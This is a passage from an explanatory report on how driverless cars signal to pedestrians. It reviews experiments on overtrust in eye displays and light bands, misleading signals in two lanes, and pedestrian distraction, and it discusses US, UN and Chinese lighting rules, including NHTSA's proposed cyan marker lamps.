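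With the band off, people felt about as safe when the van braked gently and early as when it braked late (5.28 and 5.14), although they are supposed to prefer early braking. With the band pulsing, they felt safer when the van braked early (6.21, against 5.81). In the late condition, the band started pulsing almost a second before the van began to slow.

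## When can a signal lead people into danger?

A signal is dangerous when it leads someone to step in front of a vehicle that will not stop for them. People in the Braunschweig test saved about a second by relying on the pulsing band, but their safety then depended on the band being correct. A band can be wrong, and even a correct one can be meant for someone else or distract a pedestrian from another approaching car.

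### When the signal is wrong

A car might light its band and then fail to brake, because of a fault or because its software has changed the plan. Researchers have staged such failures in simulators, usually after a run of correct signals, to test whether people have come to overtrust the signal, relying on it more than its reliability warrants.

Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019), in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, had 18 people cross a virtual street twelve times, with a banknote lying in the road as an extra reason to step out. A car appeared 39 metres away at 30 km/h, less than five seconds from the participant. Participants were told beforehand that a green walking figure on the car's grille meant it would stop and a yellow hand meant it would drive on. Nine people always saw the correct symbol, while the other nine saw the wrong one on the ninth crossing.

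Participants trusted the display from the start. Trust and perceived safety fell sharply after it showed the wrong symbol but recovered quickly, although only three trials remained. No car hit anyone, but this is weak evidence of safety because only four or five people saw the dangerous error, a walking figure on a car that kept going. Some people instead saw a hand on a car that stopped, which at worst made them wait needlessly. Even if each of five people had a 45% chance of being hit, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none of them was.

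A larger experiment in the walk-in simulator at Leeds gave a much more worrying result. Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, put 60 people aged 18 to 35 through 50 trials each. A car came round a blind corner at 30 mph with a white light band around its roofline and grille. The consent form explained that a pulsing band meant the car was going to yield. In the first 36 trials, each participant met 18 cars that signalled and stopped, six that stopped without a signal, and 12 that drove past without one. In trial 37, the band began to pulse when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept its speed.

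Thirty-five per cent of the participants walked onto the road. The car was 2.8 seconds away when the band lit up, and crossing the 4.2-metre lane at 1.4 metres per second takes 3 seconds. Somebody who stepped off the kerb as the band lit up and walked at that speed would still have been in the lane when the car arrived.

Carelessness alone cannot explain this. Kaleefathullah and colleagues left seven people out of their main analysis because they had repeatedly walked in front of cars that were not stopping, and the rest almost never did so when the band was dark. With a sample of this size, the estimate ranges widely, from about 22% to 48%, but even 22% is far above the rate when the band was dark. An experiment in which the signals are always correct cannot reveal this danger, however well the signal scores on a measure such as d'.

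#### Did people check the signal against the braking?

The timing of the signal made no significant difference to how many people walked out, although Kaleefathullah and colleagues had expected it to matter. Half of the participants had always seen the band light up one second before the car began to brake, and the other half had always seen it light up one second after. The second group had therefore never seen a pulsing band on a car that was not already slowing, so the failure should have looked odd to them.

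One possible explanation is that people had stopped comparing the light with the car's movement. But the early and late groups are hard to compare because the failed signal came on at 38 metres for everybody, about 13 metres closer than the early group was used to and about 12 metres further away than the late group was used to. The late group may have felt that they had extra time. With 25 to 28 people in each group, the experiment could also have reliably detected only a gap of about 37 percentage points or more.

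In the trials where it worked, the early signal helped pedestrians, because those who saw it before the vehicle braked crossed sooner. The same habit of crossing on the signal can put them in danger when the signal fails.

#### Can experience teach people how far to trust a signal?

The people who walked out had some reason to trust the signal, because they had seen it be correct 18 times in a row. That record could come from a signal that hardly ever fails, but also from one that fails 15% of the time, which would get through 18 encounters without an error about one time in twenty. To establish from experience that a signal fails less than once in 1,000 encounters, a pedestrian would need to see about 3,000 correct signals in a row. At two a week, that would take 29 years.

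So people cannot learn the failure rate by crossing streets, and they learn little more from one failure. After a failure in the Leeds experiment, perceived risk rose to a high level while trust and comprehension dropped. Holländer and colleagues worry that malfunctions will lead people to ignore the display, although the quick recovery in their own experiment suggests that people soon start using it again.

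Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend educating people about what the signals can and cannot do. But their participants knew what the band meant, and a third still walked out. People would also have to learn to check that the car is slowing, which would lose much of the time gained from an early signal. Holländer and colleagues instead say that designers should avoid misleading messages and prevent overtrust.

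A carmaker could also connect the band to the brakes, so that it can pulse only when the car is slowing. This would prevent the failure that Kaleefathullah and colleagues staged, but the band could no longer signal before braking began. When the band failed, late signals led about as many people onto the road as early ones, so connecting it to the brakes looks more promising than changing the signal's timing. The connection would not help a pedestrian when the car is braking for someone else.

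Even a marker lamp may carry some of this risk. Kaleefathullah and colleagues cite an experiment by Faas and colleagues (2020) in which participants feared that such a lamp could make pedestrians less attentive.

### When the car is stopping for somebody else

Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that a signal also fails, from a pedestrian's point of view, when the car stops for another person or an object further down the road. The signal is working correctly and its message is true, but a pedestrian it was not meant for acts on it.

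Suppose that a car is travelling at 30 mph and will brake at 2.24 m/s², the gentler of the two rates in the Leeds experiment, to stop for Ana. Ben stands at the same kerb, 15 metres before the car's stopping point. The band begins to pulse one second before the braking. At that moment the car is about 38 metres from Ben, and it reaches him 3.3 seconds later. Its speed as it passes him is

√(2 × 2.24 × 15) = 8.2 m/s

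or nearly 30 km/h. Ben sees a pulsing band on a car that is visibly slowing down, so both the signal and the movement encourage him to cross. A lamp connected to the brakes would make no difference to him.

When the whole band pulses, Ben can't tell that the signal is meant for Ana. He could tell from eyes that turn to Ana, unless they are on a flat screen or too far away for him to see where they point. He could also be too far away to see where a short lit segment on the band points.

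If Ben reads the eyes correctly, he waits and is safe. He also waits when the car is stopping for both of them, which delays him but does not endanger him. With two pedestrians, eyes therefore tend to make people wait unnecessarily, while a band tends to make them cross when they should wait. This favours eyes where people are close enough to read them, provided nobody takes a look from the car as a promise to stop.

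A designer who keeps the band could delay the pulse until the car has passed everyone it will not stop for. In the example, Ben would see no signal, and Ana would see one when the car was about 15 metres from stopping and had slowed to 30 km/h.

Experiments do little to test this reasoning because they usually put one participant on the street at a time. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) list this as a limitation of their own work in *Are eHMIs always helpful?* and cite a finding by Hübner and colleagues (2024) that other pedestrians significantly change how people behave and how much risk they perceive.

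### Signals in two lanes

One objection to instruction messages is that a signal on a car in one lane can lead a pedestrian into the path of a car in the next. Ye and colleagues tested this with 45 people aged 20 to 28 wearing eye-tracking headsets. Streams of automated cars passed in both lanes at 14.4 km/h, four seconds apart. In the trials that could mislead people, the cars in one lane yielded and those in the other did not.

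Some cars displayed an instruction ("Walk" or "Stop"), some displayed what the car was doing ("Braking" or "Driving"), and some displayed nothing. Because the signals were words, the results apply to eyes and light bands only by analogy.

Signals in the far lane attracted people's attention before they had dealt with the near lane. When no car had a signal, participants spent 17% of their car-viewing time on far-lane cars. When only the far lane had a signal, the share rose to 27% if the signal gave an instruction and 34% if it gave a description.

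Signals in one lane made people decide faster than no signals, but signals in both lanes made them slower. The average wait was 11.7 seconds when no car showed a signal, between 7.6 and 9.5 seconds with signals in one lane, and between 13.4 and 15.0 seconds with signals in both. With signals in both lanes, people had to reconcile two messages before they could start crossing.

Ye and colleagues counted participants as misled if they spent unusually little time both looking at the non-yielding cars and waiting for them. The researchers based the cutoffs on similar trials in which the yielding cars had no signal.

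| Message on the yielding cars | Misled when the other lane was blank | Misled when the other lane had the same kind of message |
|---|---|---|
| "Walk", near lane | 42% | 4% |
| "Braking", near lane | 16% | 29% |
| "Walk", far lane | 53% | 47% |
| "Braking", far lane | 11% | 7% |

Instructions misled far more people than descriptions when only one lane had signals, as critics of instructions had predicted.

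Ye and colleagues propose making signals consistent across lanes as a remedy. Only one of the table's four rows supports this. "Stop" on the far cars almost eliminated the effect of "Walk" on the near ones. But "Stop" on the near cars hardly weakened the effect of "Walk" on the far ones, and 47% of participants still paid too little attention to the cars directly in front of them. With descriptions, the differences between the two columns are small enough to be due to chance. Ye and colleagues suggest that people rely less on the other lane's message once their own lane has one, which does not fit the 47%. Their text also assigns that figure to a different pair of messages than their table does, although their statistical model agrees with the table.

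Pedestrians were classed as "misled" based on their looking and waiting, so a quick, confident pedestrian might meet the definition without being in danger. A more direct measure is post-encroachment time, the interval between a pedestrian leaving a car's path and the car getting there. In the near lane it averaged 2.6 seconds without signals, 1.7 to 2.0 seconds with signals in one lane and 1.2 to 1.9 seconds with signals in both. At 14.4 km/h, a drop from 2.6 to 1.2 seconds means the car was about 5 metres away, instead of more than 10, when the pedestrian left its path. The shortest interval came when one lane showed instructions and the other descriptions, as might happen if two manufacturers chose different codes.

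A pulsing band is closer to "Braking" than to "Walk", so it may mislead fewer people than the worst rows of the table suggest. That depends on pedestrians reading it as a description of what the car is doing, and many do not. The experiment did not test eye displays, and eyes that turned toward a pedestrian from a far-lane car could well draw more attention than a word.

### Does a signal distract from everything else?

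A signal on one car may take some of a pedestrian's attention even when no other car has one. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, measured this with 32 people in virtual reality. An automated car approached in one lane while a human-driven car came the other way. The automated car either showed no message or displayed "WALK" or "DON'T WALK" once it was within 25 metres.

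A signal that made people feel safer and recognise the automated car's intention sooner also made them less careful about the rest of the street. Participants rated their attention to the surroundings from 0 to 10. When the automated car yielded, the rating was 7.31 without a signal and 6.25 with one. When it did not yield, the rating was 7.11 without a signal and 5.97 with one. People also left less margin in front of the human-driven car when the automated car was displaying "DON'T WALK".

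Sun and colleagues propose showing the signal only when the pedestrian and the car seem about to misunderstand each other. Their software works out who is likely to go first. If the car will reach the crossing point in T seconds, and the pedestrian is d metres from that point and walking at speed v, the acceleration that would bring the pedestrian there at the same moment is

a = 2(d − vT) / T²

Suppose a pedestrian is 3 metres from the crossing point and walking at 1.4 metres per second, and a is the acceleration they would need to reach it at the same time as the car. If the car is one second away, a is 3.2 m/s². The pedestrian would have to speed up sharply, and will almost certainly wait. If the car is four seconds away, a is −0.3 m/s², so the pedestrian would have to slow down to meet it, and will probably go first. If the car is two seconds away, a is 0.1 m/s², and the pedestrian might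 wait or go first.

The software also estimates whether the car is likely to go or wait. It learned the threshold between going and waiting from 275 encounters that drones filmed at junctions in Germany. The display shows its message only if both parties seem likely to go or both seem likely to wait, and otherwise stays blank.

This largely restored people's attention, to 7.00 when the car yielded and 7.17 when it did not. People also started crossing sooner, 4.8 seconds after first looking at the yielding car, compared with 5.4 seconds with the fixed signal and 6.9 without a signal. Only the message's timing can explain the improvement when the car was yielding, because the message appeared in every one of those trials. When the car was not yielding, the message appeared in 17 of 32 trials, so seeing fewer messages may also have helped.

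People rated their own attention, and the ratings differed by about one point on a ten-point scale. With the adaptive signal, people also left a smaller margin in front of the automated car itself than with the fixed signal, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the smaller number of messages. An adaptive signal also makes a blank display more ambiguous, because the blank may mean only that the car has classified the situation as clear, perhaps wrongly.

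A light band may distract less than words. In *eHMI for All*, 40 people aged 21 to 30 crossed a two-lane virtual street, where an automated car in the near lane stopped for them and the human drivers in the far lane did not. Participants divided their gaze between the automated cars, the other cars and the bystanders in much the same way with a pulsing cyan band as without it. But the band started blinking only after the car had fully stopped, so it had little chance to distract anyone during the approach.

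### Drivers and cyclists

Drivers and cyclists see the band as well as pedestrians, so the same 40 people also drove a car and rode a bicycle in the simulator.

Participants who were driving had to turn left at a junction without signs or lights, where each of three vehicles had to wait for another. The oncoming vehicle was automated and gave way. Participants entered the junction after 13.79 seconds when that vehicle had a light band and after 15.05 seconds when it did not. Participants who were cycling rode straight on with the right of way while automated cars waited to turn right across their path. The band made them slower, at 20.24 seconds compared with 18.84 seconds without it.

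The researchers conclude that one design can serve all three groups, because people in every role felt safer, trusted the cars more and found the task less demanding with the band. The cyclists' times support this less clearly. A cyclist who would otherwise have ridden through may have slowed down to see whether the light would come on, and it came on late. The bicycle's brakes also responded slowly, which may have made all the riders more hesitant. A band that adds 1.4 seconds inconveniences cyclists, and it also implies that they should wait for a car's permission even when they have priority.

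The drivers' gain of 1.3 seconds also does not show that the signal made them safer, because every automated car in the experiment yielded. At a real junction, two waiting drivers could see the same pulsing band and each think it was their turn. The experiment could not test this because the driver on the right was simulated.

The researchers wanted to find out whether people would understand the light band without help, and they describe it as unexplained. But before each scenario with the band, participants read that it would blink as soon as the vehicle intended to let them cross. The results therefore apply to people who already know what the blinking means.

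### Children, older people and blind people

These experiments, too, tested mostly young adults, and nobody in the three largest was over 35. Ye and colleagues report that a signal in the near lane misled "older" participants more easily, but their oldest participant was 28, so the result is not evidence about old age. Holländer and colleagues included two people of about 80, too few to analyse separately.

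A failed signal should be more dangerous for people who walk slowly. In the 2.8 seconds that the Leeds car took to arrive, somebody walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 4 metres and has nearly left the lane. At 0.8 metres per second, they cover just over 2 metres and are still in the middle of it. Slow walkers also have more reason to want a reliable signal, because they need a longer gap to cross in front of a car that keeps moving.

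Children may misread a signal or use it wrongly, and *eHMI for All* lists this as an unsolved problem. Its design uses a light band partly because the band needs no reading, but a child still has to learn that a pulse means the car will stop, and that it may be stopping for somebody else. More signals may also make a street harder to take in. Ye and colleagues cite a virtual reality experiment by Tapiro and colleagues (2020) in which visual clutter made both children and adults miss more safe opportunities to cross.

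A blind pedestrian cannot see eyes or a light band. According to *eHMI for All*, earlier work by Colley and colleagues found that people with impaired vision prefer clear speech to other kinds of message. Speech brings back the problem of Ana and Ben, because everyone nearby hears it, and two cars speaking at once would be harder to tell apart than two cars with lights. Without speech, a blind pedestrian cannot tell from a pulsing band that a car is waiting, and gets no warning from its lights if it then drives on.

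## What do current rules and vehicles on the road allow?

American regulators are moving towards a lamp that shows a car is driving itself, but not one that shows it will stop. On 26 October 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle safety standards, published a proposal to amend Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 108, which covers lamps and reflectors. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Revives Rules for Car Bulb Size Reporting* lists the notice as document 2026-21794, *Modernization of FMVSS No. 108 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (ADS means automated driving system). The public had until 25 November to comment. Such proposals often take several months or more to become final, according to Claims Journal's *Green-Blue Lights on the Road Could Soon Mean a Driverless Car* (2026).

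### The terms

The notice would create a category of cyan marker lamp. Potter, in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*, describes these terms:

- Manufacturers choose whether to fit the lamps.
- A vehicle has between four and eight lamps, because the front, the rear and each side take either one or two.
- Each lamp sits at least 15 inches (38 centimetres) above the ground and is visually separate from other lights. A single front or rear lamp goes on the centreline, and a pair must be at matching heights.
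- The lamps are on only while the automated system is driving and nobody is expected to watch the road.
- They shine steadily, and all of them switch on and off together.
- The manufacturer cannot add further cyan lamps along the body.

*The NHTSA Wants Custom Lights To Identify Driverless Cars* (O'Neill, 2026) reports instead that the lamps would have to be on whenever the vehicle is in operation. Potter's narrower condition is more likely to be right, because *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (EconoTimes, 2026) also reports that the lamps must go off when an occupant is expected to monitor the driving.

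NHTSA has not quantified a safety benefit from the lamps. EconoTimes reports that the agency considers its information insufficient to require them on all automated vehicles and expects optional lamps to add no regulatory costs. The agency argues that a shared signal may help other road users recognise the vehicle's operating mode. Claims Journal adds that the lamps are also meant to help police, and that NHTSA wants to avoid a patchwork of signals that could confuse or distract drivers. None of these reasons depends on the lamps helping pedestrians cross sooner or more safely.

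The marker lamps are part of a larger effort to adapt standards written for human drivers. In 2025, NHTSA announced three rulemakings for automated vehicles without manual controls, including one on lighting. The same notice would limit some requirements for turn signal, hazard light and headlight controls to vehicles that a person can drive.

### The standard and the cars behind the proposal

The lamp specifications draw on SAE J3134, a voluntary standard for these marker lamps that SAE International first issued in 2019. The amendment would make a version of the standard legally binding, but only for manufacturers that fit the lamps.

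Potter traces the idea to Mercedes-Benz, which tested turquoise lamps in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025 on cars with its Drive Pilot system. Mercedes put them in the headlamps, tail lamps and door mirrors, so there were two at each end and one on each side. That would fit the proposed numbers, but the lamps inside the headlamp units would have to be visually separate from the lights around them.

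Drive Pilot is a Level 3 system, one level below the automated vehicles in most research on eye-like displays and light bands. The driver may stop watching the road but must take over when prompted. In the United States, the system worked only in slow traffic on certain motorways, where there are hardly any pedestrians. The trials could therefore show whether other drivers and the police noticed the lamps, but they provide almost no evidence about pedestrians.

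### What a marker lamp tells a pedestrian

A lit marker lamp looks the same whether the car is about to stop for a pedestrian or drive past, so it cannot help anyone tell which marked cars will stop.

Faas, Stange and Baumann found in 2021 that pedestrians feel safer when the person in the driver's seat looks at them. But when a car is driving itself, that look is no evidence that the car will stop. A pedestrian who knows that the lamp means the car is driving itself can ignore the occupant and watch the car's movement.

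The lamp might also make some people less at ease. Most people who met the German hidden-driver car of 2025 did not notice that it was automated, and some would presumably have felt less comfortable if a lamp had marked it as automated. In the 2024 Braunschweig test, people rated the van's behaviour as less safe with a steady cyan band than with no light. But they had learned to expect a pulse when the van was yielding, and people who have only seen marker lamps would not expect one.

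Because the lamps are optional, a car without a lit lamp may also be driving itself. If one car in ten drove itself and half of those had lamps, 50 of every 1,000 approaching cars would have a lit lamp. Of the 950 without one, 50 would also be driving themselves. Seeing no lamp would therefore lower the chance that a car is driving itself only from 10% to about 5%.

Pedestrians may also come to treat the lamp as a sign that a car will yield, which NHTSA does not intend. If cars with cyan lamps yield more reliably than human drivers do, people will learn that a cyan lamp usually means the car will stop. They could then step out in front of the occasional car that has not detected them. This would be overtrust, even though the lamp had worked correctly.

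### Why a pulsing cyan band would not fit

Researchers chose cyan for the yielding signal largely because it had no established meaning in traffic. The proposal would give cyan an established meaning and rule out most of the ways researchers have used it.

| Proposed term | What it would rule out |
|---|---|
| The lamps shine steadily | A pulse that shows that the car is yielding |
| All lamps switch on and off together | A lit segment that follows a pedestrian |
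| No cyan lamps beyond the permitted arrangement | A cyan band around the vehicle, or a separate cyan lamp for yielding |
| Lit only while nobody need watch the road | A cyan yielding signal on a car that a person is driving or supervising |

A steady cyan light would also no longer mean what it did in the code that Dey and colleagues used in 2024, where a steady cyan band meant that the car was driving itself and did not intend to yield. A car with marker lamps would keep them steady while it braked, stopped and waited for a pedestrian. Someone who had learned the research code could therefore wait needlessly instead of crossing. That is safer than stepping in front of a car that will not yield, but it would delay people on streets where nearly every car with a steady cyan light was willing to stop.

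Choosing another colour would avoid the limit on cyan lamps but bring back the problems that led researchers to choose cyan. According to Claims Journal, exterior lights on American passenger vehicles have for decades been red for braking, amber for turning and white for headlamps. Green has no established use on cars, but pedestrians may take it as an instruction to walk.

Despite the general preference for steady light, Standard No. 108 has long allowed drivers to flash their headlights as a signal, so a driverless car could probably do the same to show that it is yielding, without any new category of lamp. Flashing headlights did better than the pulsing cyan band in the Leeds simulator in 2022, but in the 2024 headset experiment they also encouraged people to cross in front of a car that was only slowing for a queue. Drivers also flash their headlights to mean "watch out, I'm coming through",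 which is a serious ambiguity for anyone about to step into the road.

### Eyes, screens and flashing lamps

US law has no category for eye-like displays on vehicles. Under Standard No. 108, a lamp or other device that the standard doesn't list must not impair the effectiveness of the lamps it requires. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so a company that wanted to fit eyes would first decide for itself whether they met this test, and NHTSA could dispute that decision later.

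Mechanical eyes that reflect daylight and emit no light seem unlikely to impair a headlamp. A bright screen next to the headlamps or turn signals is more doubtful, especially if the eyes blink, as the abstract eye in the 2025 Nottingham test did to show that the car was giving way. Eyes drawn in cyan light could also conflict with the proposed limit on extra cyan lamps. State laws also restrict the colour and flashing of vehicle lights, and Mercedes had to get approval from both California and Nevada for its turquoise lamps.

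The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) explicitly requires exterior lamps on trucks and other commercial vehicles to burn steadily, and departures from this rule need an exemption. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) extended the comment period on a request from the lamp maker Grote Industries to let carriers fit extra rear or side lamps that flash when Grote's system detects a risk of a rear-end collision. A pulsing band on a driverless delivery truck would presumably need similar permission, although its message would be less urgent.

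Robotaxis can also receive exemptions. NHTSA opened its exemption programme for automated vehicles to domestic manufacturers in August 2025 and reports that the first of these exemptions went to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. That exemption covers all purpose-built Zoox vehicles on American public roads. In its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), NHTSA asked for views on how to handle exemptions for commercial deployment.

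A company could in principle use this route to try a yielding signal on public streets, which would produce evidence that track tests cannot. But NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it has updated its standards, and the proposed lighting update would allow only a signal for driving mode.

### The United Nations and China

In Europe and many other countries, a government authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation No. 48 lists the lamps that such a vehicle must or may have, with the colour and position of each. In Europe, a light band would need to be added to the regulation or get an exemption for new technology. The American rules are less strict, since a manufacturer can fit an unlisted device if it is satisfied that the device does not impair the required lamps.

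A working party of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) has also drafted a Global Technical Regulation on automated driving systems themselves. The US agency NHTSA requested public comments on the draft in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Global regulations come under a separate agreement that includes the United States and China, neither of which applies Regulation No. 48. A common signal for pedestrians in all three markets would therefore need either agreement at the global level or matching national rules.

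China is studying similar ways to identify vehicles with higher levels of automation, according to Potter. By 2025 several carmakers there were already selling models with turquoise lamps that lit up during driver assistance, when the driver must still watch the road. The American proposal would require lamps of the same colour to be off in that situation. A pedestrian used to one country's lamps would therefore misjudge, in the other country, whether anyone in the car was meant to be watching the road.

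### What robotaxis show pedestrians

The signals on robotaxis in service have developed separately from the research designs and the marker lamp. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, announced in 2024 that the display on its cars' roof sensor housing would signal when the car was yielding. Pedestrians in front would see a moving pattern of light, while drivers behind would see a pedestrian symbol.

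The signal to drivers behind addresses a danger that most eye displays and light bands do not. A driver who comes up behind a stopped car may not see the person crossing in front of it and may pull out to overtake. No signal aimed at the pedestrian prevents this, and one that encourages the pedestrian to cross could increase the danger.

The pattern shown to pedestrians signals the vehicle's intention with abstract light, so it is much closer to a pulsing band than to eyes. It probably shares the band's weakness that people have to learn what it means. A pedestrian icon did better than a light band in the Shenyang experiment, but it could look like an instruction to cross if it faced the pedestrian.

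Zoox's vehicle has no driver's seat, and its two ends look alike because it can drive in either direction. A pedestrian who sees it stopped at the kerb cannot tell from its shape which way it will set off, and has to go by the colour of its lamps, which are white at the leading end and red at the trailing end. Zoox has also described speakers that can direct a sound at a particular person. This could help a blind pedestrian, and it would reduce the risk of somebody else acting on a message not meant for them.

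Neither Waymo nor Zoox has adopted eyes or a pulsing cyan band. Some small delivery robots do have eyes, such as those of the American company Serve Robotics, which have a large round pair on the front. These robots travel at about walking pace on pavements, where people are close enough to see a face. State and city rules matter more for them than the federal lighting standard.
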